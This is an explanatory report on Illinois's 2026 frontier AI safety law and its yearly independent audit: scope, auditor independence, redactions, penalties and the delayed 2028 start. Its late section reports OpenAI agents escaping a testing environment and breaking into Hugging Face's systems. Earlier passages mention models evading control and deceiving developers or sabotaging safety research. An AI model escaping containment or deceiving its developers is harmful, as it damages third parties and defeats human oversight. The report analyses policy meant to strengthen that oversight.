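# The Illinois AI audit mandate: the 2028 start date, similar state proposals and the risk that companies leave a state to avoid them

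## What has Illinois enacted, and how did it get there?

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (the Illinois Act, formerly Senate Bill 315) on July 6, 2026. The law addresses the safety of the most powerful AI models. It makes Illinois the first US state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed the law and their own safety rules. California and New York already required these companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois closely followed both states' laws and added the yearly audit.

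The audit duty is law but does not bind anyone yet. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a company's audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first reaches the Act's size threshold, whichever is later. The duty to publish a safety plan also starts in 2028. During 2027, the Act's whistleblower protections already apply, and large developers must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same two stages. The closing section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the 2027 effective date, though some news coverage of the signing dated the whole law to 2028.

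### Whom the Act covers

The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer that builds on an older model has to add the new computing to the old. A company that trains a frontier model is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Revenue from any line of business counts, and the Act does not limit the total to sales in Illinois.

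The law targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people would fall outside the definition, even if the total harm were great.

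Each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the statute. The framework explains how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risks of models that only its own staff use. The Illinois General Assembly listed ten such topics but left the content largely to the company.

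The Act most clearly covers Anthropic and OpenAI. A press release from the Illinois Senate Democrats describes the covered companies as those that develop models such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names both firms. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. That figure extrapolates from recent sales, while the Act counts revenue from the preceding calendar year, but it is so far above the $500 million threshold that the difference doesn't matter.

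The evidence that Google, Meta and xAI meet the Act's computing threshold is indirect. PPC Land cites the magazine WIRED's judgment that a separate Illinois bill, on liability, would likely apply to OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. That bill used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but was somewhat broader, because it also covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing. It is easier to show that the companies meet the revenue test. Google's parent company and Meta each take in well over $100 billion a year. Elon Musk controls both xAI and the rocket company SpaceX, and the Act adds together the revenue of companies under common control.

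It is less clear whether Microsoft counts as a large frontier developer. Its revenue is well above the threshold, but it must also train a model above the computing threshold itself, and selling access to another company's model does not meet that requirement. An official answer should come during 2027, because the Illinois General Assembly required the agency to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements.

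### Reporting, auditing and evaluating

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Under self-reporting, the company releases a model and publishes a summary of its own test results. In a compliance audit, an outside firm checks the company's records and might find that staff skipped the test for one model. In an independent evaluation, outside scientists put their own questions to the model and judge whether its safeguards are good enough. They might conclude that the model is dangerous even though the company ran every test it had promised.

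Illinois requires self-reporting and, from 2028, the compliance audit, but it does not require independent evaluation. A developer must describe in its framework how it approaches using outside parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must disclose at each release how far outside evaluators took part, but the Act sets no minimum for their involvement. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. That is accurate, but a process can work as intended and still be a poor one. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, made this point after the signing. He said that a company could do everything in its framework, have the auditor confirm it, and "it's still a risky thing to have out in the world" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI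 regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Wisor wants the next step to be outside judgments of the models' risks and their readiness for release.

### How a loan bill became an AI law

By then, a proposal for yearly audits had been before the Illinois legislature for more than a year. In February 2025 Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat, introduced House Bill 3506, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). It applied to any developer that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing, whatever the developer's revenue. It required a third-party auditor to report each year on whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol and to point out passages in the protocol that were too unclear to check. The Illinois Act has no equivalent of that last requirement, which matters because companies write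 the rules that auditors hold them to.

Didech tried again with House Bill 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill kept the yearly audit but went further than SB 315 later would. It barred large developers from using or deploying a frontier model that posed "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and it placed child-safety duties on the operators of large chatbots.

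Two other bills of early 2026 stayed closer to California's law. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, also a Democrat, filed Senate Bill 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), on February 3. Representative Kimberly Du Buclet had filed House Bill 4799 the day before. The legislature's website also lists that bill as an *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), although its formal title was the one California had used. Both bills called for published frameworks and incident reports and would have set up a public cloud computing resource called ILCompute. Neither bill's official synopsis mentions an audit. HB 4799 went to the House Rules Committee and has no recorded action after that. The Senate returned SB 3312 to its Assignments Committee on May 22, the day after it passed SB 315.

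SB 315 in effect combined Edly-Allen's bill with Didech's audit requirement. Senator Don Harmon originally filed it in January 2025 as a bill to amend the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). It cleared a committee that March and then sat unused for a year. On May 11, 2026, Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced everything after the enacting clause with the text of an AI safety law. Because the bill had already been through committee and its early readings, it reached a vote within days.

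That first AI text would have started audits on January 1, 2027. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* describes three more amendments over the next ten days, made at the request of the state emergency agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. Anthropic is one of the companies that will be audited, and the Secure AI Project is an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules. Among other changes, lawmakers postponed the audits to 2028, added the disclosure statement and a fee to fund the Act's administration, and clarified that the bill created no civil liability.

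The Senate adopted all four amendments on May 21 and passed the bill the same day, 52 to 5. All five opponents were Republicans. The House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. Accounts give different dates for final passage because Didech filed a motion to reconsider on the day of the House vote, which held the bill back until Didech withdrew the motion on May 29. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records both steps and lists May 29 as the day the bill passed both houses. By then the Republican leaders of both chambers had signed on as co-sponsors. The legislature sent the bill to Governor Pritzker on June 26, and he signed it exactly eight weeks after the AI text first appeared.

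### Who supported it and who objected

Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, said in the Illinois Senate Democrats' release that Anthropic was the first AI lab to support the bill. He gave the audit as the reason, saying Illinois was the first state to pair transparency rules with independent verification.

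OpenAI's reasons had more to do with uniformity. In April, before SB 315 contained a word about AI, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction if their laws matched. By lawmakers' estimate, which Dougherty cites, the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, so matching laws there would work much like a national law. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The argument explains OpenAI's support for most of SB 315 but not for the audit, which is where Illinois differs from the other two states. Transformer takes both companies' endorsements as a sign that they do not expect compliance to be onerous, which seems the more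 likely explanation.

OpenAI had also backed a very different Illinois bill that spring. SB 3444 would have shielded frontier developers from liability for critical harms, including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and property damage above $1 billion. The shield covered only companies that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and that had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic opposed the bill, and Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Fortune, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, later said that the company's blanket support had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. His account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's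 endorsement of a bill whose main purpose was the shield, though the company may have backed it for its reporting conditions.

The opposition came from trade groups, and nearly all of it concerned the audit. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a Senate committee on May 20 that without national standards, private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations." In a letter to Edly-Allen, the Consumer Technology Association asked Illinois to wait and see how other states' laws worked, and said there were too few qualified auditors. After the bill passed, the Computer & Communications Industry Association cited the audit when it asked Governor Pritzker for a veto (CCIA, 2026). NetChoice asked him to veto the whole bill or at least strike the audit clause (*Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

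Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, accepted everything in SB 315 except the audit. He also argues that the major AI companies are in effect regulating themselves, and critics call the law a barrier to startups (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*). Anthropic's part in the amendments gives the self-regulation charge some support. The worry about startups is weaker, at least for the audit, because a company doesn't need one until its revenue passes $500 million. The bill's industry critics also did not stay united. Transformer reported that Build American AI, the advocacy arm of a political fund backed by both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, came out in favor of SB 315 after it passed.

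NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), which Amy Bos submitted to a House committee on May 26, makes the fullest case against the bill. Bos criticized the undefined phrase "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a child-safety standard based on emotional distress, but both come from HB 4705 and are not in SB 315. The objection about auditors and standards does apply to the bill that passed. Bos also predicted that frontier AI development would move to "more hospitable jurisdictions" if Illinois imposed costs that other states did not.

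That forecast came from NetChoice, a trade group that notes its views are not necessarily those of its members. The main accounts of the bill's passage and signing mention no position on it from Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI, and no AI developer has publicly threatened to leave Illinois over the audit.

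## What does the audit cover, and what happens if a company fails it?

Section 10 of the Illinois Act, which deals with safety frameworks, requires large frontier developers to have "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section" every year. Trade groups asked Governor Pritzker to strike this requirement, which is in subsection (d).

The words "this Section" set the audit's scope, which law firms have described differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confines it to the framework requirements. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds more like an independent evaluation. Morrison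 Foerster's reading is closest to the text, but the auditor has to check compliance with all of Section 10, which is somewhat wider than the framework. Section 10 also requires a transparency report with each new model and a summary to the state emergency agency, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models that the company's staff use. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

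Other sections contain the whistleblower rules, the disclosure statement and the duty to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 72 hours. An auditor who discovered that a developer had missed that deadline would have no express duty to mention it. The failure could still fall within the audit because the framework must cover how the developer responds to such incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026 to meet California and European Union rules, provides for reporting these incidents to the authorities within the legal deadlines. If OpenAI used the same document in Illinois, missing a deadline would breach its own framework.

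### Choosing and paying the auditor

The developer picks its own auditor, and the state neither licenses auditors nor approves the choice. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm whose partners have never worked on AI could therefore qualify by having hired outside specialists. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act doesn't name any. It is uncertain whether enough qualified firms will exist by 2028.

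The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and no payment from the developer may depend on the audit's results. The developer can therefore pay a flat fee but not a bonus for a clean report. These rules stop a developer from buying a good result outright, but they do less about the auditor's incentive to keep a client, since a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire someone else the next year. The Act also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns large consulting fees from a developer has one. The auditor must disclose in its report any conflicts of interest that individual members of the audit team have, but the Act does not expressly disqualify those members.

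### What the auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The law firm Akerman calls this access controversial. It quotes the head of the trade group Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, as objecting that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors".

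That objection omits the protections in the same clause, which lets a developer require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, forbid copying, restrict note-taking and impose confidentiality. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to write such rules into the auditor's contract. It suggests adapting the rules they already use for outsiders who test their models or handle model weights (a model's numerical parameters).

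Strict rules could weaken the audit. An auditor who cannot take notes on a test log, for example, will struggle to compare it with a later document or defend a finding that the company disputes. The Act sets no limit on how strict the rules may be, and it doesn't settle who decides what is reasonably necessary. It guarantees access to "materials" but doesn't mention interviews with staff or use of the models. But a developer that withheld too much would risk breaching its duty to have an independent audit. The auditor must also describe the information it reviewed, so a careful reader of the report could notice if it reviewed little.

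### What the report must contain

The auditor's report must include seven things:

1. whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
2. any material deviations, with an explanation of each and any recommendations for improving compliance;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including which senior people are responsible and what power they have;
4. a list of the people involved in the audit;
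5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its team has;
6. the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

"Substantially" and "material" leave the auditor room for judgment. A developer could break one promise in its framework and still receive a report that it had substantially complied, and the auditor could leave out a deviation it considered minor.

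Assessing internal controls is the most demanding part of the audit. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't define the term. Latham & Watkins suggests examples such as a chief AI safety officer, board oversight of catastrophic risk, procedures for escalating incidents, and regular internal checks on whether staff follow the framework. At the end of 2025, few companies' published frameworks described much of this. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies and gave seven of them zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic, at 75 percent, described a similar post in detail. These scores reflect what the companies had written down. Some may have had such staff without mentioning them, which an auditor with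 access to internal records could check.

### Publication, redactions and what the state receives

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

A developer may redact only what it needs to in order to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published copy must state what kind of information the developer removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The developer decides what to redact, and nobody reviews those decisions before publication.

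State officials can request the audit report, but like the public, they get only the version redacted by the developer. DLA Piper finds no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the full text. Lawmakers evidently expected the state to obtain it sometimes, because they exempted unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers in the state's possession from public records requests. A company might hand over the full report voluntarily, or the Attorney General might obtain it through a lawsuit, but the Attorney General may need the full report to decide whether to sue.

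The same difficulty arises if a company redacts too much. Publishing an over-redacted report is arguably a violation, because the report would not be the "compliant document" that the Act requires, but it is hard to prove that a redaction was unnecessary without seeing the redacted text. The auditor may not be free to help, because the developer can bind it to confidentiality and the Act's whistleblower protections cover employees who handle the risk of serious incidents but do not mention outside auditors.

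### Keeping a promise and making a good one

Section 10 sets no minimum standard for a framework, so the auditor can only check whether the company followed its own. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the audit "relatively modest" for this reason. It partly defends the lack of a standard, because experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe. Its main criticism is that several companies fill their frameworks with statements such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can meaningfully check.

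OpenAI's framework has a sentence much like that one: "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains". If OpenAI consulted no external experts for a year, the auditor would still have to report that the company had followed its framework, because "may" allows it to do nothing. OpenAI also promises in the framework to publish any material update, with a justification, within 30 days. The auditor can check that promise by comparing two dates. For example, OpenAI would have broken it by changing the framework on March 1 and publishing the change on April 15.

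Some of the most important commitments are harder to audit. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless further safeguards bring them down. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it decides whether a model has reached a danger threshold partly by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence." It also promises to document why it considers the risks acceptable. An auditor can confirm that OpenAI wrote this document before the release, but has no clear authority to find a violation if the reasoning in it is poor.

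The reply to the NYU criticism is that a promise becomes enforceable once it is published. California's law already works this way, and it led to a dispute within weeks of taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its framework required safeguards to keep such models from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI had apparently not put these safeguards in place.

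OpenAI denied any violation. It said that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that neither its tests nor its experts had found that ability in this one. It conceded that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and called its framework's wording "ambiguous." Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

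An audit would have helped to settle this argument. The advocacy group ARI made the general point in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California holds companies to their commitments but has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Midas Project had to argue from public documents, but an auditor under the Illinois Act could have read OpenAI's test results and internal deliberations, and would have had to state in a signed report whether the company had materially deviated from its framework. The auditor, who would have been working for OpenAI, would still have had to decide what the disputed sentence in that framework meant.

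The dispute also gives companies a reason to write softer promises. If OpenAI's framework had said only that it "may" add the safeguards, there would have been nothing to accuse it of. Anthropic's safety policy now sets out many of its plans as public goals, and the blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked whether the aim was to avoid violating the California and New York laws. He offered no evidence about the motive, and some of the goals are research projects whose success nobody could guarantee. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company calls the goals "no hard commitments", but also that the same policy commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months. An auditor could easily check whether those reports came out on time.

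A company may also divide its promises between documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy legal requirements and keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, the document at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for practices that may go further. If only the first counts in Illinois, the audit would miss the more demanding promises. But the Act defines a safety framework as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, so the Attorney General could reasonably argue that both count.

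Companies can also use their frameworks to commit to more than the Act requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on how the company selects external reviewers for its risk reports and what access they receive. The Act does not require this kind of review, but if a developer commits to one in its Illinois framework, it has to keep that commitment, and the auditor checks that the review happened.

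To deal with companies that prefer to keep their frameworks vague, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights proposes that the emergency agency issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, and that other states set real standards for the frameworks. The guidance could encourage auditors to list passages that are too vague to check, as Representative Didech's 2025 bill would have required. The Act doesn't prevent auditors from doing this now, but they may hesitate if they want to be hired again.

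### Penalties and who enforces them

Section 25 of the Act penalizes a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that the Act requires;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to have the audit performed;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover it.

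An unfavorable audit report is not itself a violation. If an auditor reports that a company broke its framework, the violation is the company's failure to follow the framework, which the Attorney General would have to prove in court with the report as evidence. Cooley warns that audit reports could therefore become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises companies to consider in advance which audit communications legal privilege might protect. The Act does not make a favorable report a defense. The auditor looks for substantial compliance, but Section 25 penalizes any failure to comply, and severity affects only the size of the penalty, so the Attorney General could in principle sue over a lapse that the auditor thought too small to mention.

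A company that skips the audit violates the Act even if it has kept every promise in its framework. But the company doesn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations, and the Act doesn't let the state block a model because of what an auditor found. The Act also sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

The fines are small for the companies involved. At the rate Anthropic was earning in May 2026, $3 million is about half an hour's revenue. The Act also leaves unclear how to count violations. If skipping an audit counts as one violation per year, a developer with no earlier violations would pay at most $1 million for skipping the 2028 audit and at most $3 million more for skipping the 2029 audit. Some developers might find that cheaper than being audited. But they would be breaking the law openly, since everyone would notice the missing report, and the damage to their reputation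 would probably worry them more than the fine.

A company that fails an audit could also face private lawsuits. The Act gives individuals no right to sue over violations, but it leaves existing rights and remedies in place. Akerman considers it an open question whether private litigants could use a violation to support another claim, such as one under consumer protection law. For example, a business customer that relied on a developer's published safety promises might cite an audit report showing that the developer did not keep them. No court has considered such a claim under the Act.

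A separate, smaller penalty applies to the yearly disclosure statement. Under Section 18, a developer that operates a frontier model in Illinois without a current statement can owe $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or $365,000 over a full year, plus any unpaid fees. The same daily penalty applies if it fails to correct false information in the statement. The emergency agency can impose the penalty after notice and a hearing, without going to court. These sums are in addition to any other penalty under the Act, so the Attorney General might also sue the company under Section 25 for failing to send a required document.

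### One audit cycle, from hiring to lawsuit

Suppose a large frontier developer called Lakeshore AI publishes a framework on January 1, 2028. In it, the company promises to finish testing every new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks at least ten days before release, and says it "may consult outside experts" on the results.

In February, Lakeshore hires an audit firm for a fixed fee, after both sides confirm that neither has a financial interest in the other. The contract requires the auditors to read sensitive files at Lakeshore's office and forbids them to take copies away. In June, Lakeshore releases a new model. Its engineers changed the model late, and the final round of cyberattack tests ends four days after the release. In the transparency report published with the model, Lakeshore states that it completed all the required tests before the release.

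The auditors compare the test logs with the release date in September and find the problem. They also find that Lakeshore consulted no outside experts, but that is not a deviation. In their report, delivered on November 10, they conclude that Lakeshore substantially complied with Section 10, with one material deviation. They explain that it happened because managers feared losing customers to a rival, and they recommend that the head of safety approve every release in writing. By December 10, Lakeshore must publish the summary and the redacted report and send the redacted report to the state. Lakeshore removes the test scores, citing public safety, but has no good reason to remove the dates.

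The Attorney General reads the redacted report and may do nothing, since the Act doesn't require a lawsuit. If the Attorney General does sue, the late tests are a failure to comply with Lakeshore's own framework, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The false statement in the transparency report may be a second violation. Lakeshore would not be liable for the statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, for instance if whoever wrote it had relied on a test schedule that appeared complete. This exception doesn't cover the late tests. If Lakeshore loses on both counts, the court would have to decide whether the false statement was a "subsequent" violation, which would raise the maximum penalty for that statement to $3 million.

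### When the first report is due

The dates in the Lakeshore example are guesses, because the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. It requires only that a developer hire an auditor each year, and the 30-day limit for publication starts when the developer receives the report. A company that hired its auditor in December 2028 could argue that it had met that year's duty, even if the report arrived well into 2029. The Act also doesn't address drafts, so a developer could dispute one for months before the auditor delivered a final version and the 30 days began.

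The period the first audit covers is also unclear. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on January 1, 2028, so on that date there will be no record of compliance with an Illinois framework to examine. However, the law firm Wilson Sonsini interprets only the framework and audit provisions as taking effect in 2028. If so, the first auditor could review a year of transparency reports and risk summaries.

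For the framework, the auditor could check what exists on a single day or test what the company did over several months. Security auditors commonly offer both, and the Act doesn't specify which to use. A single-day check early in 2028 could confirm little more than that the company had published a framework and put someone in charge of it. An audit covering most of 2028 would be far more useful because it would probably include at least one model release. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies run a trial audit before the duty begins. This would give them practice, and the Act would not require them to publish the results.

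Companies that qualify later will have only a short compliance record when their audit duty begins. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029, and must have a framework from that day. Its audit duty begins 90 days later, on April 1.

The emergency agency must send the legislature and the governor its first yearly report on the Act, including any changes it recommends, by January 1, 2029. It may have to write that report before any company has published an audit.

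## Why do audits start in 2028, and who will be able to perform them?

The 2028 date entered SB 315 on May 19, 2026, when Senator Edly-Allen filed Senate Amendment 2, two days before the Senate passed the bill. The amendment replaced the May 11 text and postponed the audits by a year. It also rewrote most of the audit clause, and the new clause became law unchanged.

| | Text of May 11 | Text of May 19, now law |
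|---|---|---|
| Audits begin | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Safety framework duty begins | When the Act takes effect | January 1, 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None stated | Demonstrated competence, including work with experts in frontier model safety |
| Financial ties | No rule | No financial interest in each other, no pay that depends on the result |
| Failures the report must describe | Any that the auditor identified | Material ones |
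| Redactions in the copy that state officials can request | Only those that federal law requires | Also trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security |
| Agency's first yearly report | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

The amendment tightened the rules on who may perform audits but relaxed the disclosure requirements. Under the May 11 text, the Attorney General could have asked for the report and received nearly all of it.

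The bill text gives no reason for the later start. The state emergency agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had all asked for changes to the bill that month, and it is unclear which of them wanted the extra year. Levi and colleagues note that the delay gives developers time to build a compliance program and coordinate it with any they have for California and New York. Audits may have been delayed partly because the amendment postponed the safety framework requirement to the same day, and an auditor cannot check compliance with a framework that the law does not yet require. It is still unclear why the framework requirement was postponed, since California already requires these companies to publish one.

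Much of the Act still takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's final text sets no later date for the whistleblower protections, the disclosure statement, the 72-hour incident reports, the transparency report with each new model, the summaries of risk from internal use or the ban on misleading statements. In 2027, a large developer will therefore have to summarize in its transparency reports the risk assessments it made under its framework, even though Illinois will not yet require it to have one.

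### Whether the date could still change

The 2028 start date had not changed by October 2026, when *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveyed state and federal audit measures. Illinois legislators then met for a veto session on November 17–19 and December 1–3. It is unclear whether any of them proposed a different date, or whether anyone plans to before the new legislature sits on January 13, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

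Opponents of the audit have little reason to hurry, because legislators could still pass a law changing the requirement in spring 2027, months before it begins. The Act schedules no official review in time to help either side.

### The case for waiting

The Consumer Technology Association and TechNet opposed the audit altogether, the former saying there were too few qualified auditors and the latter predicting "highly subjective" judgments. Their arguments also support a later start. Kalkar and colleagues, who favor independent evaluation, also describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small. They say it overlaps heavily with the staff of the AI companies and the evaluators those companies hire, and that the bodies that would set standards and accredit auditors are only beginning to form. They worry that a mandate that takes effect before those bodies are established will let the companies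 shape them.

The lack of standards is the harder problem. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules, but nobody has written equivalent rules for deciding whether a developer "substantially complied" with a promise to manage catastrophic risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that outside assessments of AI companies usually take place under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Two auditors could therefore do quite different work at the same company and both call it an audit.

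The shortage of qualified auditors is less serious than it sounds because the Act covers so few companies. In the autumn of 2026, the evaluation group METR completed a review inside Anthropic that took about 28 person-weeks (the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If a compliance audit took as much work, auditing five developers would occupy about three people for a year. A real audit would probably need more, since METR looked at one subject and Section 10 of the Act covers many. Even so, Illinois needs only dozens of qualified people.

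### The case against waiting

The audit duty starts just under eighteen months after the signing of the Act, and the first report may come much later. METR's review estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, the eighteen months before audits begin would bring as much progress as three years at the earlier pace. METR is unsure of the figure, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3, which would change the three years to about two or four and a half. A calculation that included other developers' models gave a multiple of 1.4.

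The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. That would be before any Illinois auditor starts work. Mowshowitz accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit bottlenecks. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that anyone who expects faster progress in AI should also want outside assessment to improve faster.

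An incident in 2026 showed how little outside scrutiny there is before the audits begin. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation, in which three researchers worked for six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because it defines a critical safety incident too narrowly. A yearly audit would not have prevented the escape, but an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI was following its own rules on containing models.

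The case against waiting seems stronger, mainly because the Act requires so little during the delay. It does not require the emergency agency to write audit standards in 2027, or to train or approve auditors, so the extra year will produce more auditors only if someone else prepares them. Illinois could have begun in 2027 with a narrow audit of the promises that developers had already published in California. Checking whether a company published an update within 30 days, for example, does not require new evaluation methods.

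### Who could do the work

The large accounting firms have the staff, procedures and long experience needed to test companies' internal controls, which is the most demanding part of the Illinois report. The Act's wording also suits them, because "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of the rules that American accountants follow when they audit financial statements, although those rules contain nothing about AI safety. The firms lack technical knowledge, but the Act lets them hire experts. Independence is also a difficulty, because they sell tax, consulting and technology services to the same large companies and the Act doesn't define "financial interest".

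Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, by contrast, know how developers test models and where a test can mislead. But they are small and have relied on companies' goodwill for access. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of frontier companies, with shared networks and similar views about which risks matter. These ties do not breach the Act's rule on financial interests, but they could make an auditor slower to doubt a familiar argument.

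New evaluators are also appearing. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies with privileges like those of employees, and Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. By October there were already disputes over what such evaluators could publish. An embedded evaluator sees far more than a visiting one, but one whose business grew out of a partnership with Anthropic would struggle to show that it had no financial interest in the company. It might more easily audit OpenAI. California has also created a voluntary designation for evaluators, which could give developers a list to choose from.

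The most likely arrangement is a lead auditor working with subcontractors, which Brundage and colleagues recommend wherever the lead auditor lacks expertise. For example, an accounting firm could examine who approved a release while METR or Apollo judged whether the company had run the test it described. The accounting firm would still sign the report, so it would have to understand its subcontractor's work well enough to certify it.

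### How thorough an audit could be

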